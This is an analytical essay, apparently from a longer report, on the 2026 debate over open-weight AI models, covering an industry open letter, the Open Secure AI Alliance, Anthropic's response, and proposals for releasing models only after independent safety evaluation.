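On 24 July 2026, technology companies published an open letter against restricting open weights. More than 270 organisations eventually signed it, including NVIDIA, Google and OpenAI. So did EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Scale AI, three members of the 2022 consortium.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Its signatories accept that developers lose control of a model on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue against a ban on the grounds that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models they can run and adapt themselves. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few providers makes each failure more damaging. Open models let many teams find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

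Hugging Face's experience in July supports the point about defence. The argument about many teams is weaker for a typical consortium model, because most open models attract hardly any users, let alone testers. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The developer of a closed model can wait for evidence of harm and then withdraw the model, but by the time such evidence appears for an open-weight model, withdrawal may no longer work.

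Three days after the letter, NVIDIA and more than 30 other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), the companies called open models "defensive assets, not liabilities", but NVIDIA also said the world needed closed ones. Members also promised tools, which the letter had not done. Shivam reported that NVIDIA offered software for monitoring AI agents, Hugging Face offered a safer file format for models, and Microsoft offered tools for finding bugs. Google and OpenAI signed the letter but did not join the alliance.

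These tools could make open models safer to run and their users harder to attack. They would not stop someone from misusing weights on their own machine, because that person could leave the monitoring software off. The Alliance's best answer to misuse is therefore to improve defences for the likely victims.

Anthropic signed neither statement. In its reply, it said it had never supported a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. It argued that barring US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because those who want to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

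Anthropic thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, since developers can't easily monitor or withdraw them. Its strongest argument is that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. If so, giving everyone the same model would help attackers more than defenders.

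As a remedy, it proposes compulsory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but supports exempting less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. It also calls for tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

Critics point to Anthropic's commercial interests. The Next Web noted that the White House had accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, which gives Anthropic a direct reason to want Chinese open models restricted. Many of the letter's signatories have interests on the other side, because they sell chips, cloud computing or products that run on open models. These competing interests are a good reason to give more weight to tests than to either side's predictions.

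### Release after independent evaluation

AI companies want protection from US antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a Manhattan Institute paper by Gupta, Fuller and Speer, proposes granting it if the companies commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

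Hedlin proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers for open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only after delivery, so a consortium would still have to fund training in advance. This arrangement would nonetheless suit a consortium better than an antitrust exemption, which mainly helps large companies that compete with one another.

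For either plan to work, the evaluator would need to test the model with its refusals removed and after further training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and would need the authority to delay its release. A fixed release schedule could pressure evaluators to approve a model on time, so the agreement would have to state that a failed test overrides the schedule.

The letter's signatories and Anthropic agree on more than the public argument suggested. Both oppose a blanket ban, value wider access and support testing. They disagree about whether access to powerful models usually helps defenders more than attackers, and about what developers should have to do before release. Anthropic wants compulsory tests, while the signatories want to avoid early restrictions and respond to demonstrated harms.

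Whether to release a model openly may depend on the field. Open models have already helped defenders in cybersecurity, where a company can repair some weaknesses within hours, but nobody can distribute a new vaccine that quickly. It would therefore be consistent to publish a model that is good at finding software flaws and withhold one that is equally good at designing biological viruses.

Compulsory testing of the kind Anthropic describes would change little for most consortia, because it would probably exempt their models. It could affect EUROPA, depending on the model's abilities and where governments set the threshold. Anthropic has not said what test result should stop an open release, and the signatories have not said how much demonstrated harm would justify a restriction.
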